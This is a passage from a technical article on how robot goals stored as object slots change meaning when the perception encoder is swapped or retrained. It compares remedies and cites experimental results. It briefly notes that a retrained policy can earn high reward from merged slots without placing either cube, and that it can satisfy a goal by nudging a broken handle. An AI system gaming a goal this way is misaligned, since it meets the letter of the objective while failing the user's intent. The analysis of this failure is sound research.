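The first three arrangements now look alike. If φ treats them as equally likely, the new state "centre at 5" has a value of (1 + 0 + 0) / 3, or one third, and each arrangement receives that same value. An agent that maximises this value will bring the centre to 5 centimetres, but it has no reason to prefer the correct arrangement to the stack or the swapped cubes. The agent with merged slots that pushed both cubes to the midpoint failed for a similar reason.

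Equal shares assume that the arrangements are equally common in the data. Under the condition A₁ ≈ A₀ φ, the map should reproduce how often each camera image occurs when the centre is at 5. If the red cube was on the left in 80% of those images, the correct arrangement gets a probability of 0.8, so "centre at 5" has a value of 0.8. The swapped cubes get the same value. The translation looks much better than with equal shares, but the user's goal has not changed and the agent still cannot tell success from failure.

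A drop in the highest value the agent can reach is therefore a useful warning. That value was 1 with the old encoder, and its drop to one third shows that the new slots cannot express the goal. Translating the goal in the other direction gives no such warning. The map ψ sends the arrangement with red at 0 and green at 10 to "centre at 5" with certainty. If the builder makes that the new goal, the agent gets the maximum value for all three arrangements.

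### One cup becomes two slots

Suppose the goal is "cup at 5 cm", with a tolerance of 2 cm, and the old encoder represented a cup with one slot. The new encoder gives the body and the handle a slot each. The body stands at 5 cm, but the handle, a tenth of the cup's mass, has broken off and lies at 30 cm. The old goal specifies only one position, so there are now at least three ways to read it.

| Reading of "the cup" | What the robot compares with 5 cm | Largest error | Goal met? |
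|---|---|---|---|
| The largest part | The body, at 5 cm | 0 cm | Yes |
| The centre of mass | 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 30 = 7.5 cm | 2.5 cm | No |
| Every part | The body, at 5 cm, and the handle, at 30 cm | 25 cm | No |

Only the largest-part reading counts the goal as met. A builder who tests the new encoder on whole cups may not notice that the first two readings differ, because they agree when the handle is attached and centred at 10 centimetres, which puts the centre of mass at 5.5. The every-part reading fails even on a whole cup, unless the goal also records where the handle belongs.

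Another fault of the centre-of-mass reading is that the robot could satisfy it by pushing the broken handle 5 centimetres closer, to 25 centimetres. This would move the centre of mass to 7 centimetres, just inside the tolerance, but hardly anyone who asks for a cup at 5 centimetres wants that.

De Blanc's criterion gives some reason to choose the largest part, the body. In the old model, with the cup at 5 centimetres, a push at 5 moves the cup and a push at 30 does nothing. This stays true if "the cup" means the body, but not if it means the centre of mass, which a push at 30 moves slightly. Motion would support calling the handle the cup equally well, since a push at 30 moves it and a push at 5 does not. Only the camera image favours the body over the handle, because the body looks more like a cup. No map can preserve everything, because the old model has no state for a broken cup.

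### What a builder can do

The builder can keep the old encoder and use it only to check whether the goal holds, while the policy acts on the new slots. The goal then keeps its old meaning. In the example with the two cubes, the old encoder would still distinguish red at 0 and green at 10 from the reverse. But the robot then has to run a second network, which still makes all its old errors, possibly in the same scenes that led the builder to replace it. The policy also still lacks any information missing from the new slots, so in the example the robot could tell that the cubes are the wrong way round but not which way to move them.

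Another option is to store the goal as an image, which does not depend on any encoder, and encode it again whenever the encoder changes. This matters when slots are paired by number, as Nazirjonov and colleagues do with SlotContrast. After retraining, slot 2 may describe a different object, so pairing new slots with stored goal slots could match the wrong objects. If the same encoder processes the goal image and the current image, the slot numbers correspond again.

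Nazirjonov and colleagues encoded the goal with each world model's own encoder, as slots, image patches or a single vector. A goal image can therefore be used with very different encoders. But they trained a separate world model for each encoder, so their results do not show that a trained system would still work if its encoder were replaced.

Re-encoding also introduces choices that nobody intended. An image of the two cubes becomes "centre at 5", and nothing in the result shows that information was lost. An image of a whole cup becomes one goal slot for the body and one for the handle, so a planner that pairs every slot applies the every-part reading. A goal such as "left of" has no single image to re-encode.

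Even when the encoder divides the goal and the scene in the same way, a policy may fail to act on the new division. Qi and colleagues trained an encoder and a policy only on cubes, then tested them on T-shaped blocks. The encoder represented each block as a group of cubes. The table shows how often all the blocks reached their places.

| Objects in the test | 1 object | 2 objects | 3 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
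| Cubes (as in training) | 96.8% | 95.8% | 89.5% |
| Rectangular blocks | 98.9% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| T-shaped blocks | 53.1% | 33.9% | 13.9% |

Qi and colleagues explain that the policy had learned how separate cubes move, but cubes joined into a T move differently. The results with rectangular blocks show that an unfamiliar shape alone did little harm.

A third possibility is to keep slots for both wholes and parts, so that "cup" refers to one and "handle" to the other. This would avoid translating between the two divisions. Chapin and colleagues propose using fine slots to capture visual detail and coarse slots to group it into objects, but they did not test this. Their experiment with different numbers of slots trained a new policy each time, so it does not show whether an old policy or goal would carry over, though its results in uncluttered scenes suggest that extra slots have a drawback.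 The goal also has to specify whether it refers to the whole or the part, and a slot for the whole cup does not determine what to do once the handle breaks off.

The builder can also retrain the policy on the new slots. Retraining restores skills that depend on the format of the slots, but it cannot supply information the slots lack. Qi and colleagues trained the same diffusion policy from scratch on three kinds of input, again for pushing cubes.

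| Input to the policy | 1 cube | 2 cubes | 3 cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot attention | 93.4% | 36.4% | 25.5% |
| Deep Latent Particles | 94.8% | 91.7% | 89.4% |
| True positions and identities | 98.5% | 96.3% | 91.6% |

With one cube, the policy learned the task about equally well from slots and from particles. With more cubes, it did worse from slots, which Qi and colleagues attribute to slot attention sometimes putting neighbouring cubes into one slot. Retraining can also hide a bad translation of the goal, because a policy can earn a high reward from merged slots without putting either cube in place.

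Sharing one policy among tasks shortens retraining. *HIVE-Bench* (2026) compared twelve separate policies with a single policy for all twelve tasks in RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen benchmark. Across 17 encoders, the separate policies averaged 26.9% success and the shared ones 23.6%, but the shared policy needed a twelfth of the training steps. A builder who must retrain after each change of encoder might accept the lower success rate.

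Finally, the robot can ask the person who set the goal. This is the only option that can reveal the reason for the goal, and one answer may be enough. Asking "Does the handle have to be there too?" would show which reading of the cup is right. Asking "Does it matter which cube is on the left?" would show whether the merged slot will do or the builder needs another encoder. The robot needs to ask only when the readings lead to different results in a scene it is likely to encounter. It should show the person pictures of arrangements, because most users won't understand slots.

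The evidence for asking is indirect, because Netanyahu and colleagues tested GEM's questions only on new goals and with true positions. Each question takes about a minute, which would be acceptable for one broken cup but tedious for hundreds of stored goals.

### Swapping the encoder under a frozen policy

None of these experiments replaced a slot encoder while keeping the policy, the reward or the stored goal fixed, and no test published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have done so. The closest work uses encoders without slots.

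*Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching* (Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) connects the encoder from one training run to the controller from another without further training. The method collects pairs of images that show the same situation and fits a map τ(e) = Re + b from one encoder's vectors e to the other's. In CarRacing, a simulated driving game, an encoder and a controller from different runs scored 175 on average without the map and 822 with it, even though both runs had used the same green background. So retraining can make an old controller unusable even if the scene stays the same, and a simple map can fix this.

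In LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, the combined agents did much worse than agents trained as a whole. Ricciardi and colleagues suspect that small errors in the map cause crashes. Placing a cube on another cube may be just as sensitive to such errors.

In *Perception Stitching*, Jian, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained robot-arm policies so that their encoders could be swapped later. They described each image by its similarity to 256 reference images instead of by the encoder's raw numbers. When they combined encoders from different policies to stack a red cube on a green one, success averaged 91.1% across seven changes to the cameras or images, compared with 7.4% for a method without alignment. Policies must use this format from the start of training, so the method does not work on a policy already trained in the ordinary way.

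*Encoder Winners Do Not Reliably Transfer Across VLA Backbone Scale* (Zeng and She, 2026) tests replacement encoders in two vision-language-action models, SmolVLA and π0.5. Zeng and She froze everything else and trained only one small layer to connect each new encoder. With the best replacement, the error in predicted actions was 30% to 32% higher than with the original encoder in SmolVLA and 42% to 43% lower in π0.5. But π0.5's own encoder improved by 50% to 52% with the same kind of connecting layer, so the π0.5 result is not evidence that the replacement is a better encoder. They measured errors only on recorded actions. In the simulator, the robots succeeded in almost no attempts with either encoder, since the models had learned to control a different arm.

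These maps also assume that both encoders give the policy one vector, or a fixed number of vectors in a fixed order. Slots have to be matched first, and after a merge or a split, a slot may have no match. When only the encoder changes, paired images are easy to get because both encoders can process the same recordings.

An experiment on slots could use the simulated table with three cubes:

1. Train an encoder and a policy, then freeze the policy and the test for the goal.
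2. Replace the encoder with one of four others: the same design from another random start, one with more slots, one that splits cubes, and one that merges neighbours.
3. Run both encoders on the same images, pair the slots whose masks overlap most, and fit a map from new slots to old ones.
4. Compare the frozen policy without the map, with the map, and with the map and a newly encoded goal image. Include a retrained policy as a reference.
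5. Before the arm moves, record whether the slot that the goal selects covers the intended cube. Afterwards, record whether the cubes are in place, using the simulator's true positions.

The goals should include pairs that differ only in which cube is on the left, since a merged slot would pass the other goals by accident. With 400 attempts for each combination, a success rate near 50% would be accurate to within about 5 percentage points. If the goal still selected the right cube but success fell, the policy would need retraining. If the goal selected the wrong cube, the builder would have to correct the map or the goal first.
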